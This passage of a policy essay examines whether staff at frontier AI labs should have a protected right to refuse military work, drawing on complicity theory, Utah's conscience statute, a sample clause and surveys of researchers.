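Competition gives labs a stronger motive. Steinhorn suggests that the technology changes so quickly that a new employee's training could be out of date before it is finished. An objector in the middle of an important project would then be expensive to replace. Customers can add to the pressure. For example, the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the Israeli government. A company that has promised this will want to be sure it always has enough willing staff.

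Hospitals face emergencies and staff shortages too, but the law handles these with exceptions to the right to refuse, without abolishing it. Competition for researchers could also help objectors, because a lab might attract people by promising never to assign them to weapons work.

Finally, labs tend to treat ethical questions as the company's to settle. If an internal review has approved a project, managers may see an employee's continuing objection as an attempt to reopen the decision. Many hospitals have ethics committees and still excuse individual objectors, so a company could also review projects and excuse employees who object.

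Central review also gives staff less security than a personal right would, because management controls the reviewers. In August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which raised fears that the team would lose access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

Because Hassabis preferred trust to binding guarantees, staff who disagreed with the company also had to rely on what its leaders told them. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that senior management had insisted Google would not sign the Pentagon agreement.

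## What counts as working on a project when everyone builds one general model?

A right to refuse a project is only useful if people can tell which work belongs to it. The midwives in Doogan objected to the treatment of particular patients, and the German drug researchers objected to one substance. Many researchers at a frontier lab have nothing that specific to object to, because much of their work improves the model for every customer.

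The DeepMind employee who wrote for ZNetwork acknowledged that a company can develop AI for war even if its engineers never intended a military use, because modern models "generalise beyond the context for which they were trained". The employee concluded that only political means, such as a union agreement, can protect staff. But an agreement that let people step away from military work would still have to specify which work is military.

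A definition covering only staff who deal directly with an army would protect a handful of people, while one covering everyone whose work the army benefits from would let almost anyone at the lab refuse almost anything. A harmless original purpose isn't enough to decide who may refuse either, because a system's use can change. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns people working with robot swarms in emergencies, gives the example of a flood-mapping system that later supports border surveillance.

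### What makes someone complicit?

Philosophers who write about complicity ask whether a person's work causally contributed to the wrong, whether the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose, whether the person could foresee the wrong, and whether someone else would have done the work anyway. They disagree about which of these matters most.

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora, 2017) summarises a theory that Lepora developed with Robert Goodin, in which complicity requires a causal contribution to the wrong, or at least a potential one. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a full partner in it. Someone whose involvement has no effect is not complicit. In other cases, the degree of complicity depends on factors such as how close the contribution is to the harm and whether it can be reversed.

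An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, condenses their theory into a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

"Badness" is how bad the main wrong is. "Responsibility" depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that the act was wrong. Nobody could put real numbers into the formula, but its structure is useful. An engineer who is appalled by what an army does has no shared purpose with it, so the second half is zero, but she can still bear blame under the first half. If she had no choice or no way of knowing, both halves are zero.

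According to the same summary, a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to later harm but may not deserve blame for it, whereas consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are full partners in the wrong.

Christopher Kutz puts much less weight on causation. In his book *Complicity*, he argues that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them go into land mines. Kutz considers the engineer complicit, even if he dislikes this use, because he keeps working with the company.

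Kutz also discusses Miriam, a pacifist in a university lab. The Defense Department funds her research, which will probably end up in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes no sense without the larger project it serves, so she can't sincerely believe she has no part in it.

Pauer-Studer objects that some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She would ask instead whether people's description of their jobs as harmless is coherent, given the aims and rules of their organisation. By that standard, "I just make the model better at reasoning" is a weaker defence at a company that sells the model for any lawful military use than at one that refuses such sales.

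An AI researcher's most likely excuse is replaceability, since a large lab can usually find someone else. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, tests this excuse by imagining hundreds of criminals who send small donations to pay for a hitman, raising far more than he costs. No single donation affects whether the victim dies, yet every donor seems liable for the murder. This is awkward for theories that depend on causation, and Katz raises the same objection to Lepora and Goodin, who answer that a contribution can be "potentially essential", meaning that the wrong would have depended on it if events had gone a little differently, as with a backup assassin.

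However, the donors all wanted the victim dead, whereas most AI researchers only foresee that an army may use their work. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether foresight is enough to make someone an accomplice. Some think an accomplice must want the crime to succeed, while others think it is enough to know that one's help will make it possible.

### Six people at one lab

Suppose a lab trains one model and sells it to many customers, including an army that uses it to help choose targets. Six of the lab's employees believe this is wrong and ask to be excused from contributing to it. The lab could use any of three tests to decide whose work counts:

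- **Hands-on test.** Does the employee work directly on the army's system? This adapts the test from Doogan.
- **Purpose test.** Did the lab assign the task because of this customer?
- **Contribution test.** Does the task foreseeably make the army's use of the model possible, easier or more effective?

| Employee's work | Hands-on test | Purpose test | Contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the model on the army's network | Counts | Counts | Counts |
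| Fine-tuning the model for the army | Arguable | Counts | Counts |
| Improving tool use for all customers | Doesn't count | Counts only if the army's needs prompted it | Counts |
| Pretraining | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Testing the model's safety | Counts only if she tests the army's own system | Counts only if the lab ordered the test for the army | Counts, though it may also reduce harm |
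| Unrelated energy project | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, unless the results feed into the shared model |

The installer is the easy case, and jobs like hers exist. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises the Pentagon "cleared forward-deployed" engineers, who have security clearances and help the customer directly.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples, in this case military ones. The employee who does it may never leave the lab's office or access the army's network, so a strict hands-on test would not cover her. She could argue that preparing the army's version is part of delivering it, much as Lady Hale counted the first dose of drugs as part of the treatment. The purpose test covers her without that argument, because the task would not exist without the army as a customer.

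Tool use is a model's ability to operate other software, such as a search engine or a database. An employee who improves it may have office workers in mind, but the army could use the same improvement to combine intelligence from several systems. Her work counts as project work only under the contribution test, unless the lab prioritized it because the army had asked for it. In that case it would also count under the purpose test, even though every customer gets the improvement.

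Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, gives a model most of its general abilities. No customer could use the model without it, so the pretraining researcher has contributed to everything the army does with the model, though very indirectly. Even her routine choices about training data can matter. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that nobody can reliably stop personal information in commercial models from contributing to military surveillance and targeting.

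The safety tester is the hardest to classify. Her work might stop the model from misidentifying a school as a barracks, and it would be strange to refuse that on grounds of conscience. But her work may also make the sale possible. OpenAI says it originally held back from classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. A tester at such a lab could reasonably conclude that finishing her work would allow the army to use the model. The Pentagon agreement also keeps cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Those researchers would be working on the customer's deployment and would pass all three tests.

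The energy researcher is in roughly Liguori's position, with no military project to refuse. Unless her results improve the shared model, she makes no identifiable contribution to the targeting, so Lepora and Goodin would probably not call her complicit. Kutz might, if he thought working for the lab meant taking part in everything it does.

### Which test gives a project an edge?

The contribution test is closest to what many objectors believe, but it is too broad, since it covers five of the six employees and could easily cover the sixth. A lab that adopted it would in effect let staff refuse to improve its main product and keep their jobs. The hands-on test is too narrow, since it may protect only the installer and would cover the fine-tuner only if interpreted generously.

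Ranking the six by how hard they are to replace would produce yet another result. A leading pretraining researcher might be almost irreplaceable, while several colleagues could probably install the model instead. But replaceability is a poor test for a right of conscience, because it would protect only the lab's stars, and the assassination fund example suggests that a replaceable person can still be complicit.

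The purpose test seems the best of the three for an employment rule. It covers the people whose jobs exist because of the army, and the lab should know why it assigned a task. It still leaves out the pretraining researcher, who may have a serious moral objection. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that looking at researchers' intentions misses the harms caused when other people repurpose their research. This is a good criticism of the purpose test as an account of moral responsibility, but a weaker one of its use in deciding which tasks an employer must excuse.

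A more practical weakness is that management writes the task descriptions. If an army wants better analysis of aerial images, the lab can call the work a general improvement in vision and assign it to anyone. Something similar has happened at universities. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) discusses an analysis of US Defense Department grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023, which concluded that the label "basic research" gave scientists moral shelter while still enlisting them in a military agenda. Some of the programmes aimed to build long-term relationships with university researchers or to train students for the defence workforce. Anyone applying a purpose test would therefore have to check who requested the work and who paid for it, whatever the lab called it.

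Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia describe AI researchers as "implicated subjects", a term for people who contribute to or benefit from a harmful system without directly causing the harm or controlling the system. They don't mean it as an accusation. The description fits the pretraining researcher well, but it doesn't identify any task she should be able to decline. They mostly suggest broader remedies, such as avoiding military funding, joining a union and taking collective action.

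Alex Turner takes a stricter view of colleagues who had pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he argues that continuing to build Gemini after Google has given up control over its military uses looks very much like support. On this view, transferring within the Gemini team would not solve the problem. Jeff Dean, who had signed the pledge, left Google in August 2026. Turner praised him for honouring it, but noted that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon deal.

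A lab could also make the boundaries between projects clearer by reorganising its work. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends that institutions disclose military funding and keep civilian and military staff, models and infrastructure separate, partly because researchers and labs could otherwise become lawful targets in a war. Separation would also make refusal simpler, because an objector could ask to stay on the civilian side. But both sides would still use the pretraining researcher's work unless the lab pretrained a second model from scratch, which would be very expensive.

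### Nobody can refuse what they don't know about

All of this assumes that the six employees know about the army. At Google, many would not have known. Even Turner learnt from a Signal chat group that the company had signed the Pentagon agreement.

In Lepora and Goodin's formula, someone who has no way of knowing about her contribution bears no blame for it. Secrecy therefore gives employees an excuse while taking away their chance to refuse. But people can be at fault for not knowing what they should have known. Turner writes of the pledge-signers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". They knew that Google had agreed to uses it would not be able to see, so ignorance is a weak defence for them.

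Sometimes the company that sells a model doesn't know how it was used either. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the defence contractor Palantir that uses Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said "we don't know exactly how these models were used", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said he thought a human had made the final decision, as Anthropic's policy requires. The article points out that it is hard to see how he could know this. A week before the strike, Anthropic had told Fortune (2026) that it had not discussed with the Pentagon the use of Claude for specific operations.

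If Amodei can't find out, an engineer on Claude's pretraining team has no chance. Anthropic also had stricter contract terms than Google.

Isolated classified networks make the problem worse. The Google employees who wrote to Pichai in April warned that military uses on such networks could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reports. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", which normally means customers send requests to the company's own servers. Turner guesses that Google instead supplies servers inside the military's isolated network, where Google can't see the requests.

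OpenAI says its arrangement is different. It runs the model in the cloud, operates its own safety systems, and claims it can independently verify that the Pentagon does not cross its red lines. If so, some OpenAI employees can learn a good deal about how the military uses the model. But they have security clearances and can't share classified details with a colleague who is deciding whether to keep improving the model's tool use.

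### What would a lab have to disclose?

An employee deciding whether to refuse might need three kinds of information, and secrecy affects each differently.

The contract terms are the least sensitive: who the customer is, what it may do with the model, and whether the lab can monitor it. Google could have told staff this much about the Pentagon agreement, since the press soon reported its main terms. The April letter asked for full disclosure of the company's current Defense Department contracts, according to Quartz (2026). Some contracts will be so secret that a lab can't admit they exist, and people without a clearance would have no way to object to that work.

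Employees would also need to know about their own tasks, including which customer asked for the work and whether the army's version of the model will contain it. The lab has this information and can often share it without revealing anything about military operations. For example, a manager could tell the tool-use engineer that a defence customer had requested a feature without saying what it was for.

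How the army uses the model is the hardest information to disclose. The government may classify it, and under an "any lawful use" agreement the lab may never learn it. The contribution test often depends on this information. A lab can apply the purpose test using its own records, which is another reason to prefer it.

Disclosure also has to come early enough to inform a researcher's choice. The pretraining researcher may finish her work before the army becomes a customer. By then she can't remove it from the model and can only decide whether to work on the next one. Information is also of little use without the power to act on it. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* criticises efforts to make AI researchers more aware of military uses when their institutions give them little ability to contest or refuse those uses.

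How much an objector needs to know depends on what she objects to. A pacifist can decide as soon as she learns that the customer is an army. An engineer who accepts military logistics but not automated targeting would need to know how the army uses the model, and if the army runs it on a classified network, her employer probably can't tell her. She would have to either refuse all work for that customer, including work she might have accepted, or carry on without knowing.

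## What would a workable right to refuse contain?

In 2024, Utah legislators gave government employees a right much like the one the DeepMind campaigners want. The Utah Code's *Reasonable accommodations for government employees* (2025), the current text, requires a public employer to grant a reasonable request to skip a task that conflicts with an employee's religious beliefs or conscience, unless doing so would cause undue hardship or one of several exceptions applies. Conscience means a sincere belief "as to the rightness or wrongness of an action or inaction", so it need not resemble a religion.

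The statute covers only public bodies, as the law firm Littler points out, but these include state universities. An AI researcher at the University of Utah could therefore ask to leave a military project, while an engineer doing the same work at a private lab would have no such right.

### Why protect a conscience that isn't religious?

Michael Petersen, who sponsored the bill in the Utah House of Representatives, and the law professor Robin Fretwell Wilson defend it in *Ordinary Conscience and Pretend Offenses* (Wilson and Petersen 2024). They compare two delivery drivers who ask not to carry alcohol. One is a Muslim, who can rely on Title VII if the employer is large enough. The other grew up with an alcoholic parent and saw what drinking did to the family. Wilson and Petersen think both drivers deserve the same consideration.

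They also think secular objectors shouldn't have to depend on the EEOC's non-binding definition of religion, especially as the agency might support an objection under one administration but not the next. Many objectors have no comprehensive system of belief and just think one task would be wrong. An early draft in the Utah Legislature covered only beliefs guiding "all aspects of an individual's choices", but legislators dropped that phrase. Without it, the definition could cover an engineer who objects to a single customer.

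The right is useful to people of any political persuasion. The bill began with an employee who did not want to make a poster for a drag queen story hour, but it would also help a librarian who objected to removing banned books.

However, part of the argument applies only to governments, which have no shareholders and which Wilson and Petersen think owe their citizens special respect. They concede that the same protection may be "a big ask of private employers", so supporters of a right to refuse at Google need a further argument.

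### Barth's proposal for AI developers

Whittney Barth's *AI's Discriminatory and Divine Encounters in the Workplace* assesses what existing law does for religious employees who deal with AI, then considers whether a model like the conscience protections for abortion in health care could fill the gaps. In her interview with Van Witsen, Barth limits her proposal to technology workers who develop AI systems. Developers could still refuse on religious grounds, but those with secular objections would no longer have to present them as religious.

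Barth would start with developers because they see how the technology is changing and can raise concerns early. She thinks protecting their consciences would benefit society as well as the objectors, partly because some friction makes people slow down and think. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* (2025), an article from her research centre, illustrates what can go wrong without friction with the example of Boston's public schools, which used mathematical modelling to set their start times without first consulting parents. An objector could make a lab slow down and reconsider, but only if somebody with authority hears the objection, so quietly transferring the objector would create very little friction.

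Barth came to the subject through the case of Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google. The company suspended him in 2022, and later fired him, soon after he claimed that its LaMDA language model was sentient. He said his spiritual beliefs had partly inspired this view. A right to refuse might not have saved his job, since he got into trouble for making a claim and not for declining a task.

Barth accepts that objections could sometimes stop a company from developing a technology the way it wants. She doubts this would hinder innovation overall, though no lab has tested that prediction.

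### What if the refused work is urgent?

Barth thinks that harm to third parties, a common worry about conscience rights in health care, is a less "salient" concern in technology. She is probably right about most assignments, but her argument is weakest for urgent safety and security work.

Suppose a lab discovers that criminals are using its model to break into hospital networks. Only one engineer on call understands the safeguard that failed, and she refuses to repair it because an army uses the same model. Patients could be hurt while the lab looks for somebody else, so her refusal has much the same effect as a midwife's refusal in an emergency. The lab could switch the model off until a colleague arrives, but a sudden shutdown could also endanger people if other customers depend on it.

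Now suppose the lab asks her to secure a new version that it has not yet delivered to the army. If she refuses, the lab can postpone delivery, and the delay endangers nobody unless the army urgently needs the system to protect people. The Google engineers who declined to build the air gap in 2018 were in roughly this position. If managers delivered an insecure system anyway, they would bear most of the blame for any harm.

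An emergency exception should depend on whether people would face serious harm if the work waited, whatever the lab calls the task. Utah's exceptions would not settle the hospital case, because one covers training and safety instructions, such as fire drills, and another covers police officers, paramedics and other first responders. A public employer would have to argue that excusing the on-call engineer caused undue hardship.

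The exception also needs limits, because a lab racing its competitors may regard every release as urgent. It should apply only when nobody else can do the work in time, and managers who use it should have to explain why in writing afterwards.

### Who may refuse, and which work?

The simplest rule would cover only a lab's own employees, but contractors may do the same work with less job security. If an agency employs them, the lab can't easily promise them other work at the same pay, but it could at least promise not to ask the agency to remove someone over a single refusal.

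Managers need slightly different treatment because a project may depend on them to staff it. A lab could let an objecting manager pass the project to another manager, as long as she does not obstruct it or pressure her team to refuse. A right that existed only in an American union contract would usually exclude managers, because US employers have no duty to bargain over supervisors' working conditions.

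The rule could apply to a list of subjects, such as weapons and surveillance, or to any work. A list would help managers predict refusals, but it would exclude someone who objects to automating other people's jobs. Utah's statute covers any "specific job, duty, or function", which at a frontier lab could include pretraining. The purpose test would be a better limit, though it would not protect researchers who think it reckless to make models more capable.

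Some employees will refuse work that was plainly part of the job they accepted. A lab could deny them the right to refuse, which would stop anyone from joining the defence team and then declining to do defence work. But beliefs change, and Seyfarth Shaw's *Navigating Religious Accommodation Requests and Legal Risk* (2026) advises American employers that a religious belief can be newly adopted. A fairer compromise would let these employees refuse but require less effort from the lab to find them another job.

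### Sincere beliefs and reasonable requests

If the company could reject any objection it found unreasonable, managers who had already approved a project would be judging whether it was immoral. Testing only whether the objection is sincere avoids this, but it makes false claims easier. For religious requests, the law firm Seyfarth Shaw advises employers to generally presume sincerity unless they have objective evidence against it. A lab could do the same for secular beliefs, but it might question an engineer who volunteered for military work last month and objects only now that the deadline has moved to a holiday weekend.

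Reasonableness still matters when deciding what the employer has to do, but nobody has to decide whether the employee's belief is correct. Wilson and Petersen imagine an accountant whose faith forbids him to be near dead bodies and whose employer assigns him to a building with a temporary mortuary. His request to move is reasonable if the accounting department occupies three buildings, but it may not be if all the accountants work in one.

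In Utah, employers can also consider how many requests the employee made in the previous 12 months and how many colleagues they would have to excuse as well. Counting past requests discourages abuse, but it could hurt a consistent pacifist at a lab with many military customers. Counting colleagues makes the right weakest when an objection is widely shared. A lab would do better to consider only the refusals it has actually received, as American employers must with religious requests.

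### Deadlines and information

In Utah, an employee must submit a written request explaining the conflict within two days of being assigned the task. The employer must reply at least five days before the task is due and give reasons if it refuses the request. If the task is due almost immediately, the employee can object orally.

These deadlines suit a clerk who can see at once what a permit application is for. An engineer may learn only after months of work that an army asked for the feature she is building. Her deadline should run from the day she learns the purpose. This would make some refusals more expensive for the lab, giving it an incentive to tell people the purpose earlier.

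Utah's statute does not require employers to disclose a task's purpose. A lab could tell everyone the purpose at the start, which would be the most useful option but might reveal confidential customers to people who don't care what the work is for. It could instead answer employees who ask, as Turner proposed. If secrecy prevents an answer, the lab should say so and let the employee decline on that ground, because otherwise classified work would be the hardest kind to refuse.

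The request should be confidential too. In 2014 Eric Moutsos, a Salt Lake City police officer, asked to swap out of performing motorcycle manoeuvres at the head of a Pride parade. His department put him on leave, and its chief publicly linked the case to bigotry. Moutsos resigned. Utah's law now treats such requests as private records. Confidentiality would protect an AI researcher from the same kind of publicity, but she should remain free to discuss her objection.

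Researchers could raise an objection informally before starting a formal procedure. UASD's *Religious Accommodation Policy*, which applies the Utah statute to school staff, encourages employees to talk to their supervisor first. The supervisor can agree immediately and put a note in the file.

### Pay, shares and promotion

A right to refuse would be of little use if using it ended an employee's career. Utah prohibits employers from responding to a request by dismissing someone, cutting their pay, or withholding a raise or promotion they would otherwise have received, but only if the request is "meritorious". A late draft, the Utah Legislature's *Government Employee Conscience Protection Amendments* (2024), protected anyone who submitted a request. Limiting protection to meritorious requests makes it risky to ask in good faith when the answer is uncertain, which is often when a procedure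 is most useful.

The remedies also have a gap, because the Utah statute lists none for an employee who is passed over for promotion. A court can excuse the employee from the task, or order the employer to reinstate someone who lost their job or rank, with back pay.

Frontier labs would also need a rule on share awards, which Utah's statute does not cover. Awards that an objector already holds should keep vesting on schedule. Future awards are harder, because a lab may in good faith give larger ones to the people on its most valuable project. Guaranteeing the objector the same amount would reward her for work that others did, but without any protection, managers could punish her by moving her to an unimportant project. The lab could assess her new work on its merits and have an outsider compare her awards with those of similar colleagues.

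### Handover, disputes and lack of other work

An objector should leave usable notes and answer questions about work she has already done. Some objectors will see even this as helping the project, much as some doctors who object to a procedure see referring the patient to another doctor as helping with it. A reasonable limit would be a short handover, with no obligation to recruit or train the replacement.

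If a researcher and the lab disagree, a line manager can decide fastest but also has a project to finish. A company ethics board might be more detached, though management usually appoints it. Courts are independent but slow. In Utah, employees have 180 days to sue after receiving the employer's response, and they must prove that excusing them would not have caused undue hardship. This would be especially hard to prove at a lab, because the company has the staffing records. Wilson and Petersen see value in not letting employees win damages, which gives employees little incentive to sue. Legal fees could still deter people from suing, so Utah lets the court award those.

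A small panel would suit a lab better for most disputes. The company and the staff could each choose one member, and an independent person could chair it. Cases involving classified work would need members with security clearances, which might limit membership to people who are comfortable with such work.

Utah lets an employer refuse a request that would leave the employee without enough work for their pay. This protects taxpayers but does not require the employer to look for different work. German courts expect employers to look for other work before they dismiss an objector. FordHarrison advises American employers that ordinary administrative costs and temporary workarounds often do not amount to undue hardship when the request is religious. A large lab should therefore have to search properly. A start-up with one customer may find nothing, and keeping an objector on full pay indefinitely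 could ruin it. A fairer rule would allow a paid search for a fixed period, followed by dismissal without blame if the search fails.

### An illustrative clause

The following wording is only an illustration. No lab, union or legislature has proposed it.

1. This clause covers all employees, including managers. The company will not ask an agency to remove a contractor for a refusal that the clause would protect.
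2. You may decline a task assigned for a particular customer or use if you sincerely believe that doing it would be morally wrong.
3. You may ask who or what a task is for. The company will answer within five working days. If secrecy prevents an answer, you may decline the task for that reason.
4. Send your request within ten working days of learning the purpose, with a short explanation. You need not do the task while you wait. The company will keep the request confidential.
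5. The company will reply within ten working days. It may refuse only if it shows that you are insincere or that excusing you would cause substantial hardship.
6. You will hand over existing work but need not find or train a replacement.
7. You must help in an emergency if delay would put people at risk of serious harm and nobody else can do the work in time. The company will give you written reasons afterwards.
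8. The company will offer you comparable work at the same grade and salary. Your existing share awards will keep vesting. Nobody may hold an honest request against you, even if it fails.
9. If there is no suitable work, the company will keep looking for three months on full pay, or one month if your job offer described the work you declined. It may then end your employment without alleging misconduct, and may not stop you from joining a competitor.
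10. Either side may take a dispute to an independent panel, which will decide within 20 working days. Its decision is binding.

For example, a hypothetical engineer named Ruth improves a model's ability to interpret images. On Monday her manager asks her to make the model better at recognising vehicles in aerial photographs. The task description mentions only "general vision work", so she asks who requested the feature. On Thursday he replies that it was a defence customer, but that he can't say how the customer will use it.

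Ruth writes the following week. She believes it is wrong to help an army choose targets, and nobody can assure her that the feature won't do that. She also asks to stop improving image recognition for other customers, because the army's model will include those improvements.

Eight working days later, the company excuses her from the aerial task but not from the general work, because no particular customer or use prompted the general work. Ruth thinks this distinction is morally arbitrary, but clause 2 supports the company. The company then offers her a job testing old software at a lower grade, claiming nothing else is available. She challenges the offer before the panel, which finds a vacancy at her own grade in a team working on medical scans and orders the company to offer it to her. Ruth accepts and hands over her notes. A colleague finishes the aerial feature, and the army gets it a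 few weeks late.

Ruth would have lost at the start under Utah's deadline, because she would have had to object by Wednesday, a day before she learnt who the customer was.

### How could the rule become binding?

A lab could adopt the clause as company policy, a union could negotiate it, or legislators could impose something similar.

| Route | Who can enforce it? | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
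| Company policy | Employees, but only if the policy is part of their contracts or otherwise legally binding | Management, unless the policy is part of employees' contracts |
| Collective agreement | In the United States, usually the union; in Britain, employees whose contracts include the clause | The company and union together, though the company can try to drop it in later negotiations |
| Statute | Employees if legislators let them sue, otherwise a government agency | Legislators, though courts can interpret it narrowly |

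A policy is the quickest route because management can adopt it alone. It can also cover managers and offices in several countries.

A collective agreement would also give an objector a union to help argue her case. The London campaigners would need Google's consent to bargain over the clause, but Google may agree to this more readily than to their position on the Pentagon contract, because it could keep its customer.

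Only a statute could bind labs that will not adopt a rule voluntarily. American legislators are still willing to create conscience rights, at least in health care. Mondaq's *Conscience Protection Laws* (2026) reports that Tennessee and Idaho passed broad protections for health care providers in 2025, and that another Utah law on religious belief and conscience took effect in May 2026. The Utah law on government employees passed 60 to 7 in the House and 21 to 5 in the Senate. A bill restricting powerful technology companies would probably meet more resistance.

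Legislators would have trouble writing deadlines and handover rules that suited both a start-up and Google. They could instead guarantee the basic right, protect anyone who asks in good faith to be excused, and let labs and unions settle the rest.

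## What would the right achieve, and what speaks against it?

A right to refuse would matter most if many people used it, or if the few who did were hard to replace. Surveys give a rough idea of how many researchers and developers object to certain work, but they are much less useful for predicting what those people would do.

### How many people would use it?

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a survey of 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area. A polling firm ran the survey by smartphone in mid-2024. About 60% of the respondents worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees.

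One survey question was about what respondents would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could help someone spy on citizens. Of the respondents, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

The 26% includes people who would complain to a manager and then perhaps do the work, so the share who would refuse may be smaller. The sample was also not random. But Miklian and Hoelscher point out that refusing a task can damage a career, and some of the 74% might refuse if refusing carried no such risk. More than half of the developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

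Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied what people did after they developed an ethical concern. They surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. Military use was the most common worry, which 17 people raised. Because the participants volunteered, the study can't show how common any response is, and only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time. It does show the range of responses:

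- A few people asked for another project and got one, though some thought this took seniority.
- Some threatened to quit. One engineer told a manager to fire him because he would not rush out a hospital software update that might endanger patients, and management reconsidered the update.
- Others resigned, often after managers had rejected a compromise.
- Some pretended to comply. One engineer who had to build a tool for getting past spam filters deliberately built it badly.

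One respondent's company already had a version of the right, a policy that nobody had to take part in software projects involving military use.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an older survey, specifically of AI researchers. In autumn 2019, the survey went to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of it. Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets without a human, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on them. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to research such weapons.

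Among those who opposed work on these weapons, 75% said they would actively avoid the project, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. The first figure is less well known but more relevant to a right to refuse. Since the 42% amount to 31% of all respondents, the figures imply that about 55% of all respondents would try to stay off the project. Many more people seem to want an exemption than are prepared to leave. Opposition also depended heavily on the task, since only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

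These answers are now seven years old, and most of the respondents worked in universities, where they were unlikely to face the choice.

### Do people do what they say they would?

Researchers risk nothing by saying in a questionnaire that they would resign. More than 5,000 people have signed a 2018 pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. But Alex Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that nearly all the senior people in AI he asked to act against the Pentagon agreement declined. Several senior Google employees did signal that they would take a firm stand if Jeff Dean confronted Sundar Pichai, but Turner saw no sign that Dean ever threatened to leave.

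By early May 2026 about 1,000 people had signed the staff letter against military uses, a DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan. Only a handful have publicly resigned over the issue since. This suggests that the 31% is a poor guide to how many would actually leave. It doesn't prove that anyone was insincere, because signing a letter is not a promise to resign and some people may have left quietly.

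*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in job applications. It surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. On average, respondents ranked pay first among six considerations in choosing a job, and ethical concerns last. The survey then told respondents who had applied to a company about any conduct there that conflicted with their stated concerns. Only 55% of those told of such conduct said it made them less likely to apply for a job there. The sample was small, and applying for a first job is different from refusing a task in an existing one.

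A right to refuse would probably narrow the gap, because it would let people act on a belief without losing their income. Nobody has measured by how much. Actual use could be well below 26% for ordinary military work, or above it for work most researchers abhor.

### When would refusals slow a project?

Suppose 31% of a lab's engineers refuse to work on a weapons project that needs 20 people. If 200 engineers have the right skills, about 138 of them remain willing, almost seven times as many as the project needs. The lab can still staff the project, and the customer may never notice the refusals.

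Now suppose the project needs 10 specialists and the lab has only 12. On average about eight would be willing, which is too few. If each person decides independently, the chance of finding at least 10 is about 23%. The same calculation gives very different results at other rates of refusal:

| Share who refuse | Willing out of 200 (20 needed) | Average willing out of 12 (10 needed) | Chance that at least 10 of the 12 are willing |
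|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 10.8 | 89% |
| 26% | 148 | 8.9 | 36% |
| 31% | 138 | 8.3 | 23% |
| 55% | 90 | 5.4 | Under 1% |

Even if 55% refused, the large pool would have more than four times as many willing people as it needed. The small pool would run short at much lower refusal rates, because it can spare only two people.

In practice, specialists who work together influence one another. If all 12 followed one respected colleague who had a 31% chance of refusing, the project would have either 12 willing people or none, and the chance of staffing it would be 69%. When colleagues decide together, refusals may be less likely to leave a project short of staff, but the shortage is far worse if they do. The 12 may also have joined the team because they like defence work, in which case few would refuse.

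A shortage would usually delay the project rather than stop it, because the lab could hire or train two people, or redesign the work. It could also use AI to do more of the work. If that cut the number of specialists needed from 10 to 6, the chance of finding enough would rise from 23% to about 95%. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely expects researchers to lose their leverage once AI systems can fully automate AI research, and urges them to use it before then. After that, a right to refuse would still protect researchers' consciences, but it would rarely delay a project.

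### What would objectors and their employers gain?

The main argument for the right is that people should not have to choose between their livelihood and their integrity. Defenders of conscientious refusal in medicine make the same argument. Widder and colleagues' study includes software engineers who faced this choice. One was so distressed by what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. Another spent weeks in bed with depression after managers dismissed his concerns.

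Protecting researchers' integrity justifies the right even when the project goes ahead unchanged, so this argument doesn't depend on how easily the lab can replace those who refuse. An employer can object that many jobs are distressing and that it can't excuse everyone from work they hate. But a person who finds a task immoral will also blame themselves for doing it, and a large lab can excuse them from most assignments with little disruption.

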